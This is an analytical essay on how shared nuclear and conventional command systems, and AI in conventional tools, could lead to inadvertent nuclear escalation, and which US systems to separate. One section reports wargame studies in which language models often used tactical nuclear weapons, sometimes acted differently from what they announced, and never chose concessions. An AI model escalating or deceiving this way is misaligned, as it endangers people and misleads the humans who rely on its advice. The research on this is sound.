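# Separating Nuclear and Conventional Command Systems to Limit AI-Driven Escalation

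## How a conventional attack on shared command systems can lead to nuclear war

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, sensors and links through which a country's leaders learn that they are under attack and direct their nuclear forces. In the United States, and almost certainly in Russia and China, some of these systems also serve conventional forces. For example, a satellite that would detect a nuclear strike also detects launches of conventionally armed missiles. Specialists call such links between nuclear and conventional forces entanglement. They worry that in a purely conventional war, one side could disable a shared satellite or radar to gain an advantage in the fighting, and the other could mistake the loss for the start of a nuclear attack.

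Proposals for "disentangling" would either separate nuclear and conventional command systems or keep conventional operations away from nuclear ones. Artificial intelligence (AI) adds to the problem. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) warns that AI could disrupt orders or sensor data, and that a state could mistake an AI-enabled cyberattack for an assault on its nuclear capabilities. But a conventional strike can lead to a nuclear one without AI, and analysts described the basic process decades ago.

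Barry Posen's book *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991) argued that conventional NATO attacks on Soviet radars and missile submarines could make Moscow fear a disarming nuclear strike. In 2017, Caitlin Talmadge examined the same risk in a war between the United States and China. *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018), by James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, extended the argument to satellites and radars far from the battlefield, and considered Russian or Chinese strikes on the United States as well as American strikes on Russia or China. A 2021 brief from the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, lists all three works among the most important on the subject. Acton uses the term C3I (command, control, communication and intelligence), which is broader than NC3 because it also covers conventional operations.

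### What NC3 does, and why conventional forces share it

The Pentagon gives NC3 five functions: monitoring the situation, planning, decision-making, directing the forces, and managing them through training, deployment and maintenance. In an attack, satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor within minutes of lift-off, and ground radars then track the missile. Staff compare the two sources and tell the President whether an attack is under way. If the President orders a response, command posts pass the order to bombers, missile silos and submarines. NC3 must meet what Cortino and Murphy call the "always/never" requirement, which is that a presidential order must always get through and no weapon may ever go off without one.

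The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) estimates that the US nuclear command system comprises 250 individual systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The armed services built it piece by piece over decades, often in separate programmes.

Some of the sharing is due to physics, because an infrared sensor detects a hot rocket plume but not the type of warhead the rocket carries. Sharing also saves money. Acton (2019), in *Why Is Nuclear Entanglement So Dangerous?*, points out that countries would have to buy more satellites if each one could communicate with only nuclear or only conventional forces. The US Space Force's hardened Advanced Extremely High Frequency communications satellites provide links for both.

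### Four forms of entanglement

Acton, Li and Zhao, in *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement*, a Carnegie brief of September 2018, described four forms.

The first is the threat that conventional weapons pose to nuclear forces and command systems. Ground-based warning radars were one of their examples. Satellite images from the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, reproduced by The Aviationist (2026), appear to confirm that Iranian strikes damaged a US-made AN/FPS-132 early-warning radar in Qatar. The United States relies on radars of the same family in Alaska, Greenland and elsewhere to track missiles heading for its own territory. Iran has no nuclear weapons, so Washington had no reason to read the strike as preparation for a nuclear attack. The episode is therefore evidence that these radars are physically vulnerable, but it is little guide to how a strike by a nuclear-armed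 opponent would look.

Dual-use weapons are the second form. According to reports available in 2018, China's DF-26 missile came in a single version that could carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead. An enemy who attacked one believing it was conventional might destroy a nuclear weapon, and Beijing might conclude that its deterrent was the target. The US B-2 bomber is also dual-use. It belongs to the nuclear force, and Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. space and cyber forces lead early phase of Operation Epic Fury* describes how B-2s struck Iranian nuclear facilities with conventional bunker-busting bombs in June 2025.

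Dual-use C3I systems matter most to Acton's argument. The brief's example, the US early-warning satellites, still holds. In April 2026, General Stephen Whiting, the head of US Space Command, said that his command passes launch warnings both to forces in the field and to national leaders (Combs, 2026, *No one can hear you screen*). During the Iran war, infrared satellites fed data into a regional missile-defence network, according to Diálogo Américas.

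Co-location, finally, means that nuclear and conventional forces or their command posts occupy the same sites. In 2018, some American and Russian ports hosted both nuclear-armed and non-nuclear-armed submarines, and some Chinese missile bases ran both nuclear and conventional brigades. Acton and colleagues inferred from the Chinese bases that command systems might share sites too, though this is weaker evidence. There is some reason to expect these arrangements to last. *Entanglement* (Acton, Arbatov and colleagues, 2017), a volume with Russian and Chinese contributors, traced the Russian practice to cost savings and administrative convenience. The Chinese contributors wrote that China had mixed its forces for reasons other than protecting the conventional ones, but was discovering that the mixing might protect them.

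### An attack on early-warning satellites

Suppose Russia and NATO are fighting a conventional war in Europe. Russia fires conventional ballistic missiles at regional targets. American satellites detect each launch and alert the missile defences, which shoot down enough missiles to make the attack fail. Russian commanders decide to blind the satellites so that the next salvo gets through.

Acton uses the term "incidental attack" for a conventional strike on a dual-use asset that is meant to weaken the enemy's conventional operations but also weakens its nuclear operations. Zhao and Li report in the 2017 volume that some Chinese experts have recommended that China consider destroying US early-warning satellites in a conventional war to weaken US operations. It is less clear whether a government would follow this advice. Zhao and Li think the United States probably overestimates China's readiness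 to use anti-satellite weapons, and the volume's Russian contributors thought early-warning satellites would probably go unharmed in a non-nuclear war.

If the attack happens, it could push the war towards nuclear use in three ways. Acton and his colleagues treat them separately, but here they follow one another in a single scenario.

#### Misinterpreted warning

In Washington, officers see that the satellites have stopped sending data. The radars still work, but they detect a missile only in the middle of its flight, and an intercontinental missile can reach the United States in under thirty minutes. The American warning system also needs two kinds of sensor to agree, and now only the radars are working.

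The officers do not know why Russia attacked the satellites, but they know that the satellites help to cue the defences that protect the American homeland against a small nuclear strike. A Russian leadership planning such a strike would want to disable those satellites first, so Washington may infer that one is coming. Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear* quotes Acton on the American view: "it looks like Russia is preparing for nuclear war."

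*Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and-Control Capabilities* (Acton, 2018) describes a US nuclear response to Russian attacks on its satellites as possible but not the most likely response. Washington might threaten to use nuclear weapons if the attacks continued. It might also bomb anti-satellite weapons deep inside Russia, a serious step if it had previously avoided striking there to limit the war. Russia would still have its original reason for attacking the satellites, and if it continued after a nuclear threat, Washington would have to either carry out the threat or drop it. The Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review had already announced that the United States might consider using nuclear weapons in response to a non-nuclear attack on its nuclear C3I. Acton later called that threat disproportionate and thought adversaries might dismiss it as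 a bluff.

#### The damage-limitation window

Now suppose that Washington reads Russia correctly, as trying to win a conventional battle. There is still pressure to act.

US strategy openly aims to limit the damage that the country would suffer in a nuclear war. In practice, that means attacking the enemy's nuclear weapons before they can be launched (counterforce) and intercepting some of the rest. Both tasks need elaborate C3I to find mobile missile launchers and cue interceptors. With the early-warning satellites failing, and perhaps other satellites next, American planners may reckon that they will no longer be able to do any of this if the war turns nuclear in a week. They may therefore decide to attack Russia's nuclear weapons now, while they still can, or to protect what remains of the system by striking Russian anti-satellite forces. Even the fear of an imminent attack on the satellites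 could produce this reasoning.

Acton accepts that the window for damage limitation was never open. In a preface added after publication, Acton writes that the United States could not take away Russia's or China's second-strike capability, meaning the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack, and that damage-limitation operations would almost certainly fail. Acton's claim is about decision-makers, who plan for these operations anyway. Political leaders may not grasp how poor the odds are, and in a large war they may be reluctant to give up the option. The mechanism therefore depends heavily on what a few people believe at the time, which outsiders cannot check.

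#### Crisis instability

The United States retaliates. Russia's early-warning radars also track objects in space and could help guide attacks on satellites, so American commanders strike the radars to protect their remaining satellites. They see this as a defensive move in a conventional war.

Moscow sees the United States destroying the equipment it uses to detect a nuclear attack. Russian leaders have long feared an American first strike, nuclear or conventional, and may infer that their nuclear forces are next. A state that fears losing its nuclear weapons has a reason to use them, or at least move them, before that happens. This is crisis instability, the oldest of the three mechanisms and the one closest to Posen's. Acton and colleagues expect Russia to begin with measures short of nuclear use, such as dispersing mobile missiles, putting bombers on alert or making nuclear threats. Washington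 could see any of these as preparation to fire first. They think Russia might, in extreme circumstances, use a few nuclear weapons to frighten the United States into stopping.

Russia's launch procedures make its ground radars especially sensitive targets. The Russian contributors to the 2017 volume thought that losing the country's early-warning satellites might lead Moscow to start the launch sequence for its intercontinental missiles. Under standard procedures, the launch would probably wait until the ground radars either confirmed an attack or were lost. An American campaign against both satellites and radars would therefore weaken the safeguard of waiting for radar confirmation.

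China would probably behave differently, since it has pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, but it might still disperse its missiles, which could be misread in the same way. Acton noted in 2019 that China seemed to be considering a launch-under-attack posture, in which a state fires on warning of incoming missiles, before they land. Such a posture would make strikes on Chinese warning systems more dangerous. The mechanism applies less to the United States, which in 2018 had little cause to think that Russia or China could disarm it.

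### Why the risk may be growing

Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, names better conventional weapons as one of four drivers: anti-satellite weapons, precise long-range missiles and cyber weapons can all be used against C3I. With cyber operations, the victim may also mistake code planted for spying for code planted for sabotage. On anti-satellite weapons, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *A Conflict in Space Could Go Nuclear. It Doesn’t Have To* reports that in September 2026 the US Air Force Secretary publicly acknowledged for the first time that the United States has weapons in orbit.

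A second cause is growing reliance on dual-use assets, which new weapons can increase without anyone planning it. If the United States fields long-range hypersonic gliders with conventional warheads, early-warning satellites would probably be Russia's and China's best means of detecting a launch. Satellites previously used only to detect nuclear attack would then have a conventional role too, giving the United States a reason to attack them in a conventional war.

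Acton's third driver is the loss of redundancy. After the Cold War, the United States cut backup systems to save money. The National Interest's *How Russia, China or America Could Accidentally Start a Nuclear War* cites Acton's example of two radio networks for reaching missile submarines, one of which has closed. Outsiders cannot tell whether Russia or China has also lost redundancy. The United States may now be regaining it in missile warning, since the Space Force plans to spread the task over many satellites in lower orbits.

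The last driver is doctrine. All three countries are developing plans for conventional war that include attacks on the enemy's C3I. The Iran war suggests how ordinary such attacks have become. US General Dan Caine said that space and cyber operations had disrupted Iranian communications and sensor networks. The Space Review's *The Iranian use of space operations during Epic Fury* shows that Iran destroyed satellite terminals at the US Fifth Fleet's headquarters in Bahrain. According to a Washington Post count published in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Iran damaged or destroyed at least 228 structures and pieces of equipment at US military sites, including radar and communications equipment.

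### Inadvertent and accidental escalation

In the satellite scenario, Russia hits its intended target but misjudges how Washington will react. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 monograph from the research organisation RAND, calls this inadvertent escalation, in which an attacker acts deliberately but does not see that the act crosses a line that matters to the enemy. Its main historical example is Korea in 1950. The leaders of the United Nations forces considered the chance that China would intervene, dismissed it, and sent their troops north, and China then sent in its army.

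Accidental escalation starts with an act that no commander intended. On 24 August 1940, a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force bombed Berlin the following night, and that raid contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz. Better equipment, training and procedures can make such accidents rarer, but they do not stop a commander from hitting the intended target and misjudging the response. Threats do not help much either, because a commander in that position does not realize that the strike is escalatory. Acton's remedies therefore begin with making officials aware of the danger.

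No nuclear war has tested any of the three mechanisms, so Acton reasons from published doctrine, the capabilities of weapons and sensors, and each side's stated fears. Some analysts doubt that the danger is so great. The Atlantic Council's *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?* observes that states have already attacked dual-capable systems without nuclear war following, and suggests that entanglement may even deter attacks, since leaders may judge such targets too risky to attack. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) adds that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that leaders often hold back when the stakes are high, as American policymakers did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The Russian contributors to the 2017 volume think that only luck prevented a catastrophe at several moments in that crisis. The crisis is also a poor guide to the effects of losing early-warning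 satellites, because the United States did not bring satellites into its missile-warning system until the 1970s.

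## Finding where AI-enabled conventional operations touch nuclear systems

Each of Acton's scenarios begins when a conventional operation damages or threatens something with a nuclear role. A defence ministry's first practical task is to find where its own plans could do this. AI makes the task harder because militaries are building it into so many conventional tools. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) counts more than 100 NC3 systems in the US Air Force alone, and adds that a far larger number of ordinary networks, sensors and platforms feed into the nuclear system or could do so. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, wants governments to map the ways AI in all of these systems might influence nuclear decisions, "ranging from most likely to most dangerous".

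### Drawing up the map

The work can proceed in four steps:

1. List the assets with a nuclear function on both sides, including shared satellites, radars, headquarters and data links. For the other side's assets the list is an intelligence estimate, so each entry needs a note of how confident the analysts are.
2. List the AI-enabled conventional tools that could strike, hack, track or report on those assets.
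3. Trace each contact between a tool and an asset. Record what the tool would do, who would approve it, and what the other side would see.
4. Rank the contacts by risk.

The Federation of American Scientists proposal *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* would give US agencies a standard method for assessing AI inside nuclear command systems, with stricter oversight where a failure could directly cause escalation. Shanahan would extend this assessment to the conventional systems around them.

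CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025) offers three factors for the ranking, one of which is the role of humans. To assess that role, a ministry should ask whether the person who approves an action has the time and information to refuse it, since a signature alone is little protection.

Another question is whether an AI system becomes a single point of failure. If the same model processed both the satellite and radar data in the American warning system, one error could corrupt both, and requiring them to agree would provide little protection.

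The remaining factor is whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. Where it does, each side has more reason to strike early.

Any map of where AI-enabled conventional operations touch nuclear systems will have gaps. Shanahan warns that no current model or simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis, and considers exercises and wargames crucial but insufficient.

### Autonomous weapons and command posts

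Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, gave an early account of how an autonomous weapon could strike the enemy's theatre command system, which runs the regional war, and hit a part that turns out to be linked to the nuclear command system.

Two mistakes could produce this result. The software might select a target that the commander never meant to attack, which would be accidental escalation. Or the weapon might hit the building the commander intended to hit, without anyone on that side knowing that it had a nuclear role. That would be inadvertent escalation, and better targeting software would not prevent it unless someone had entered the building's nuclear role into the system.

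Horowitz and colleagues also describe a third party hacking an autonomous weapon during a limited war and using it to attack targets that both sides had so far avoided. During heavy fighting, the victim would have little time to work out who was responsible.

### Ukraine's strikes on Russian radars and bombers

Drones have already hit Russian nuclear forces and their warning system. A June 2025 paper from SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, cites several cases in which Ukraine used AI-enabled drones against strategic bomber bases and early-warning radar. In May 2024, Ukrainian drones damaged the early-warning radar at Armavir in southern Russia. In March 2025, Ukraine struck the bomber airfield near Engels. On 1 June 2025, in Operation Spider's Web, it launched drones from trucks near several air bases. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while US officials estimated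 that the drones had hit about 20 and destroyed about ten.

The bombers can carry nuclear weapons, but Russia had been using them to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine, so Kyiv had an ordinary military reason to attack them. AI seems to have played a modest part. Ukraine's security service said that operators steered the drones in Spider's Web, and that AI kept some of them on a planned route after they lost their signal. People had chosen the targets, so the operation is better evidence about attacks on nuclear forces than about weapons that select targets on their own.

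Russia responded to Spider's Web with large conventional missile and drone attacks on Ukrainian cities. It had revised its nuclear doctrine in November 2024. SIPRI notes that the new version puts more emphasis on "aerospace attacks" as a condition for nuclear use and names drones alongside aircraft and missiles. The aerospace clause concerns a massed launch that crosses the Russian border. Another clause, already in the 2020 doctrine, covers attacks on sites whose loss would disrupt a Russian nuclear response, which could plausibly include an early-warning radar.

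Russia did not use nuclear weapons. Damage to a radar or to part of the bomber fleet evidently does not trigger nuclear use automatically, even where the doctrine allows it. But Ukraine, like Iran, has no nuclear weapons to follow up an attack on a radar, and Russia still had other radars, its land-based missiles and its submarines. A few attacks are also weak evidence about rare outcomes. Even if one such strike in fifty led to nuclear use, several strikes would most likely pass without it.

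### Cyberattacks on shared satellites

SIPRI gives the example of a sophisticated AI-assisted cyberattack on a space system that supports both conventional and nuclear weapons. This attack raises the same problem of misinterpreted warning that Acton describes, but with a different weapon.

An autonomous tool could also enter a system that nobody chose as a target. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that autonomous cyber tools, including defensive ones, could "stumble into" an adversary's strategic military networks. Suppose a commander approves an intrusion into the terminals that link a regional headquarters to a satellite. A tool free to explore might follow the connection into the satellite's control network, which also handles nuclear communications. The ministry should therefore map the networks the tool could reach, as well as the one its operators intend to enter.

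It is unclear whether AI favours the attacker or the defender here. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) examined nine arguments that cyber conflict favours the attacker and nine that it favours the defender. It also listed 44 ways AI might affect the balance or the character of cyber conflict, and found no single answer. A ministry would have to judge each satellite network separately and reassess it as the tools improve. CNAS recommends investing in AI-enabled cyber and space defences, partly because an adversary has less reason to attack a system that can withstand the attack.

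### Tracking mobile missiles and submarines

AI-aided surveillance can endanger nuclear forces without damaging anything. Mobile launchers and submarines survive by being hard to find, and a state that believed its enemy could find them all would face pressure to strike first in a crisis, before it lost them. The enemy might be looking only for conventional launchers, but software that can find those will probably find nuclear launchers too.

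In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz and colleagues (2026) point out that a disarming strike requires more than finding the weapons. An attacker would have to track mobile launchers across a whole country at once, pass their positions to the striking forces, and hit them before they moved. Some scholars have argued that satellites passing over the roads every 24 minutes, together with long-range aerial surveillance, could track the launchers well enough. Horowitz and colleagues reply that this assumes working sensors and an enemy that takes no effective countermeasures, which is unlikely once a conventional war has begun.

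Submarines are even harder to target. The attacker must detect a vessel, confirm that it carries ballistic missiles, and keep tracking it while a weapon comes within range, which can take hours or days. Cheap underwater drones have short-range sensors and limited endurance, and they can exchange data only slowly and over short distances. To disarm a fleet, the attacker would have to succeed against every submarine at nearly the same time, because one surviving weapon could destroy a city.

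SIPRI concludes that large and varied arsenals will probably remain relatively secure in the near term, while smaller ones, such as those of India, North Korea and Pakistan, may become more vulnerable. But submarines stay in service for decades, so the longer term matters too. OpenAI has sketched a hypothetical, not a forecast, in which AI makes undersea sensing research progress ten times faster by 2030. By 2040, navies would then face sensors that current submarine programmes did not expect until far later.

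Leaders may also react to a capability that does not exist. Horowitz and colleagues warn that a government which wrongly believes its deterrent is vulnerable might raise alert levels or delegate launch authority. A ministry should therefore include a surveillance programme that an adversary fears, even if its own engineers doubt the programme's capabilities.

### AI output in intelligence reports

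Nuclear-armed states' promises about AI mostly concern the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine have said in some form that humans will stay in control of that decision. Shanahan saw no evidence in 2025 that any of them intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems, but considered AI's spread into neighbouring systems "all but certain". Nuclear decision-makers could then unknowingly rely on a picture of events that AI had shaped.

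Suppose an image-recognition model generates a report of missile launchers leaving their base. An analyst uses a language model to summarise that report with a dozen others, and the summary goes into an assessment for the conventional campaign. Nuclear planners later draw on the assessment, which includes neither the image-recognition model's confidence score nor any indication that software identified the launchers. If a second report used the same model, the planners may mistake it for independent confirmation.

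SIPRI divides decision-support systems into those that organise information, those that predict events and those that recommend actions. Even a system that only organises information can push a reader towards an escalatory conclusion through its layout and phrasing. Prediction works well when physics governs the outcome, as with a missile's point of impact, and much less well when the software has to infer what a leader intends. Users also tend to accept automated output without checking it (automation bias), especially when time is short. The danger is greatest in states such as Russia and the United States, which keep forces ready to launch within minutes. Where warheads are stored apart from the missiles, officials have more time to find a mistake.

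At a minimum, Shanahan proposes disclosing any generative AI used in assessments that support nuclear planning. Planners would then at least know what to question, even though the output would be no more accurate.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested how language models behave when they give orders or advice in a crisis. In an early experiment, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had models run invented countries in a wargame. Most of the models escalated, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Two 2026 studies tested newer models and got very different results on how readily they resort to nuclear weapons.

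In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of its games, Gemini in 79% and Claude in 86%. All-out nuclear war was rare, and only Gemini chose it deliberately, in one game. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because random accidents in the simulation made its chosen actions more extreme.

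Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked models for advice instead. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In those 76, eight models each had to recommend either no escalation or the threat or use of conventional or nuclear force. The researchers varied the country receiving the advice and gave each model every prompt five times. Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of the answers recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons, but less than 2% recommended using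 them.

Part of the gap between the studies comes from what they count. Payne reports the share of games in which a model used nuclear weapons. Games averaged about 16 turns, and if turns were independent, a 2% chance of nuclear use on each turn would produce it in only about 28% of games that long. Playing against an opponent that is also escalating probably accounts for much of the remaining gap, along with differences in the scenarios and options.

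The inconsistency in the second study may be more useful to a ministry than either set of totals. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked once would see one confident answer and no sign that the next might differ. The advice also varied by country, with models choosing nuclear options in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States, although Jensen and colleagues note that some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine.

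AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that people will not hand nuclear decisions to machines, because opponents could manipulate the input data and there are no data on fighting nuclear wars to learn from. That is a fair objection to treating Payne's games as a forecast. It applies less to Jensen and colleagues' benchmark, where the model only makes recommendations. But neither experiment showed the advice to officials, so neither measures how much it would change their actions. Jensen and colleagues also had no human answers for comparison.

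### How AI could prevent mistakes

Some of the same tools could make nuclear war less likely. If software recognises a missile launch sooner, leaders have longer to think. Horowitz argues that this could reduce the pressure to act on a false warning. Better surveillance could also reassure a government that no surprise attack is under way. Better identification could help a commander notice that a target has a nuclear role.

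Horowitz is sceptical of arguments that assume militaries are careless. Armed forces want their systems to work and test them, and doubts about whether they can validate AI have slowed its adoption in the United States. Tired or badly trained people also make fatal mistakes. Horowitz thinks states are more likely to take dangerous risks with AI when they don't trust their second-strike capability.

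This is a reasonable case, though Horowitz concedes that there is no empirical evidence to settle it. It is weakest where nuclear and conventional forces share command systems. Horowitz argues that states already plan for conventional defeat, so a fast AI-enabled war need not undermine deterrence, but accepts that this entanglement complicates the argument. Testing is less reassuring, too, when a tool built for conventional use supplies information to nuclear staff whom its testers never considered. The map should also record the benefits of each link, because cutting one could remove a useful warning along with a source of error.

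### Ranking the contacts

Applying CNAS's factors to a war between the United States and either Russia or China might give the following provisional ranking. The judgements in the table are illustrative, and classified information could change any of them.

| Priority | Contact | Role of humans | Single point of failure | Offence and defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cyberattack on a dual-use satellite network | People approve the operation, but the tool may go further | Serious if few satellites or control stations do the job | Unclear; varies by network |
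| 2 | AI output in reports to nuclear staff | People decide, perhaps unaware of the AI | Serious if several reports rely on one model | Attackers may corrupt the data |
| 3 | Autonomous strike on a command post | Depends on who selects the target | Less serious if the enemy has working backups | AI may help weapons get through jamming |
| 4 | Tracking of missiles and submarines | People still decide whether to strike | Low for large, varied arsenals | Hiding still has the advantage |

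The cyberattack comes first because it could leave a nuclear-armed opponent unable to see whether an attack was coming. Unmarked AI output is probably the most likely point of contact in daily work, and a ministry can begin to deal with it without an adversary's agreement. Against a country with a small arsenal, tracking might move from the bottom of the list to the top.

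## Deciding which of a state's own systems to separate

Once a ministry has mapped the points of contact, it has to decide what to do about the shared systems it owns. Snyder and Blanc (2023), in *Unraveling Entanglement*, a report from RAND, dislike the word "entanglement" partly because it makes this sound like an all-or-nothing decision. They prefer "non-dedicated systems", meaning systems that a state uses for nuclear command but does not reserve for it. A state can have a few of these or many, and can give them minor jobs or vital ones. For each one, it has roughly four options:

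| Option | What it protects against | What it costs | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve the system for nuclear use | Attacks meant to weaken conventional operations | A replacement for conventional users, and idle capacity | Losing it would suggest an attack on nuclear command. Only an audit would reveal conventional traffic creeping back |
| Split its functions between two systems | Loss of nuclear links when an enemy attacks conventional ones | Two sets of satellites, terminals and staff | If both fail together, they still share a ground station, supplier or piece of software |
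| Keep it shared but add backups | Sudden loss of the nuclear function | Extra equipment, and practice in switching over | Links drop out one by one, perhaps in an order nobody expected |
| Share the hardware but separate data, software and AI models | Errors, intrusions and bad AI output spreading from conventional work | Duplicate software and testing | Hard to see, unless independent models disagree about the same event |

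The first two options help leaders work out an attacker's intent. Backups preserve the nuclear function but leave that intent unclear. Separate software does not protect against a missile or a jammer, and two AI models may make the same mistake if they were trained on the same data. A ministry can combine the options, though the first two are physically impossible for some systems.

### US military satellite communications

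The U.S. Space Force is dividing the functions of the country's most secure communications satellites between separate successors. The six current Advanced Extremely High Frequency (AEHF) satellites, launched between 2010 and 2020, carry both "strategic" traffic, including nuclear orders, and "tactical" traffic for forces in the field.

The Evolved Strategic Satcom (ESS) programme will handle the strategic job. Boeing won a $2.8 billion contract in July 2025 for the first two satellites, with an option for two more, according to GovExec's *Space Force Taps Boeing to Build Next-Gen Strategic Comms Satellites* (2025). Boeing expects to deliver the first two by 2031, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's report gives 2032 as the target for initial operations. The Space Force has since awarded $287 million for mission-planning software, which Space Systems Command's *Space Force advances Evolved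 Strategic SATCOM with Mission Planning Phase 3 award* describes as vital to the ground segment.

Several smaller programmes will take over the tactical job. One is Protected Tactical Satcom-Global. Viasat and Intelsat will build its first two satellites for $437.7 million, and the Space Force expects to launch them in 2028 (Breaking Defense, *Space Force contracts Viasat, Intelsat for first of new anti-jam communication sats*, 2026). The Space Force also plans to put a new encrypted signal on American, allied and commercial satellites. AEHF still carries both kinds of traffic.

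Reducing the risk of escalation does not seem to have been the main reason for the split. In *Space*, a 2012 article, Pawlikowski, Loverro and Cristler, two senior Air Force space officials and a retired colonel, made the case largely on cost and resilience. A heavy satellite costs less per pound than a light one, so designers kept adding functions. The satellites became so expensive that the Air Force bought fewer of them, which made each one more important and each design change riskier. The article proposed smaller satellites with fewer functions to reverse this trend. A 2013 Air Force Space Command white paper added that dispersing functions would change how adversaries chose targets and improve deterrence, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Case for Disaggregated Space Architectures*.

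At least one politician did make the escalation argument. Jim Bridenstine, then a member of the House space subcommittee, told Aerospace America in about 2017 that attacking a tactical satellite should bring a conventional response, while attacking a strategic one "would be more escalatory". The Air Force made the main decisions between 2017 and 2019, and *Reversal of nuclear-conventional entanglement in outer space* (Wilson and Rumbaugh, 2023) concludes that the split owed more to acquisition reform and bureaucratic dynamics than to strategy. The recent announcements fit that account. Space Systems Command's *U.S. Space Force advances satellite communications modernization* gives resilience and protection from jamming as the reasons for the tactical satellites.

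Nobody planned this benefit, and it could easily be lost. Space Systems Command says that ESS will let the President and other leaders direct US forces around the world, which could include conventional forces. If commanders come to rely on ESS for conventional orders, an enemy will again have a reason to attack it in a conventional war. The Space Force would need a rule about what ESS may carry, and someone to enforce it after tactical satellites start failing in a war, when commanders would be most tempted to use ESS instead.

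Martin Faga, a former head of the National Reconnaissance Office, doubted that the split would make satellites less vulnerable to jamming or hacking. That is a good argument against splitting them for resilience, but a weaker one if the aim is to limit escalation, because an enemy could jam every tactical satellite without affecting the President's link to the nuclear forces. The analyst Loren Thompson warned that several high-quality satellites might cost more than one, but a separate tactical satellite may need less of the expensive hardening that protects electronics from nuclear explosions.

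### Missile warning

The same approach would not work for early-warning satellites, whose infrared sensors cannot distinguish nuclear missiles from conventional ones. If the United States built one constellation for nuclear missiles and another for conventional ones, both would detect the same exhaust plumes. Russia would still have a reason to blind the satellites helping to shoot down its conventional missiles, but it could not be sure which ones those were.

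The practical choices are therefore backups and separate processing. Six satellites launched between 2011 and 2022, along with sensors in other orbits, now provide warning from space. In 2017, General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, which directs US nuclear forces, called these satellites "big, fat, juicy targets". *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reports that the Space Force has retired the last two satellites of the previous generation as it prepares to field a new warning system. If the sensors were spread across many satellites, losing a few would no longer leave a whole region uncovered.

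Separate processing would start when the satellite's data reach the ground. One team could use its own software to cue missile defences in the field, while a second team, with different software, used the same raw data to judge whether a nuclear attack was under way. An AI model tuned to catch every short-range launch will probably raise more false alarms. A missile-defence crew may accept that, but the system that informs a President's advisers should not be tuned the same way. Keeping the two apart would stop a hurried update to the battlefield software from changing what the advisers see, though it would not help if the satellite stopped sending data.

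*Modernizing Space-Based Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (Hays and Mineiro 2024) describes how the United States carries some of its nuclear-detonation sensors on GPS satellites, which also guide conventional weapons and aircraft. Physics does not require this sharing. The sensors could fly on their own satellites, but that would be a costly way to protect a function already spread across many satellites. Losing a few GPS satellites would reduce coverage without ending it, so backups are probably the better choice.

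### RAND's case for sharing

Snyder and Blanc think that academics have overstated the danger of shared systems and that the United States can manage it. Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs American bombers and land-based missiles, commissioned their work.

Snyder and Blanc reviewed Cold War documents and found that the United States had only a few specialised nuclear command systems, such as the Emergency Rocket Communications System, which communicated with certain nuclear forces. Some analysts assume instead that the country used to keep nuclear and conventional command separate and has recently let them mix. Short-range nuclear weapons were so widespread that their units relied on general-purpose communications, and planners treated any system that could carry a nuclear order as available for the job. Snyder and Blanc also found no evidence that officials had ever designed command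 systems to avoid inadvertent escalation. Officials wanted systems that would survive a long, limited nuclear war. The longer study behind this history is not public, so outsiders cannot check how thorough the search was.

They also argue that some sharing is unavoidable, such as for missile warning, and that separation would not convince an adversary anyway. Nothing physical stops the United States from sending conventional orders over a network it calls nuclear-only. To be sure that it never did, Russia or China would need continuous and intrusive inspections, which no nuclear power is likely to accept for its command system.

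Finally, Snyder and Blanc argue that sharing systems between nuclear and conventional forces can make command more robust. If a nuclear order can travel by many routes, an enemy has to destroy many systems to stop it. A President who still has working links has less reason to escalate early. They would also add hardened equipment, mobile and hidden sites, and procedures for restoring service quickly.

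The report is more balanced than its headline finding suggests. Snyder and Blanc accept Acton's point that newer conventional weapons can threaten nuclear command in ways that Cold War weapons could not. They also name several ways in which sharing could make matters worse:

- If an attack on a shared network begins to weaken nuclear command, US leaders may not know whether the attacker intended that. They may also misjudge how quickly the remaining links will fail, and escalate before they lose more.
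- When each system matters less to nuclear command, an enemy has less reason to hold back from attacking it.
- Conventional forces may come to depend on systems without nuclear hardening, which would give an enemy a reason to use a nuclear weapon against those systems.
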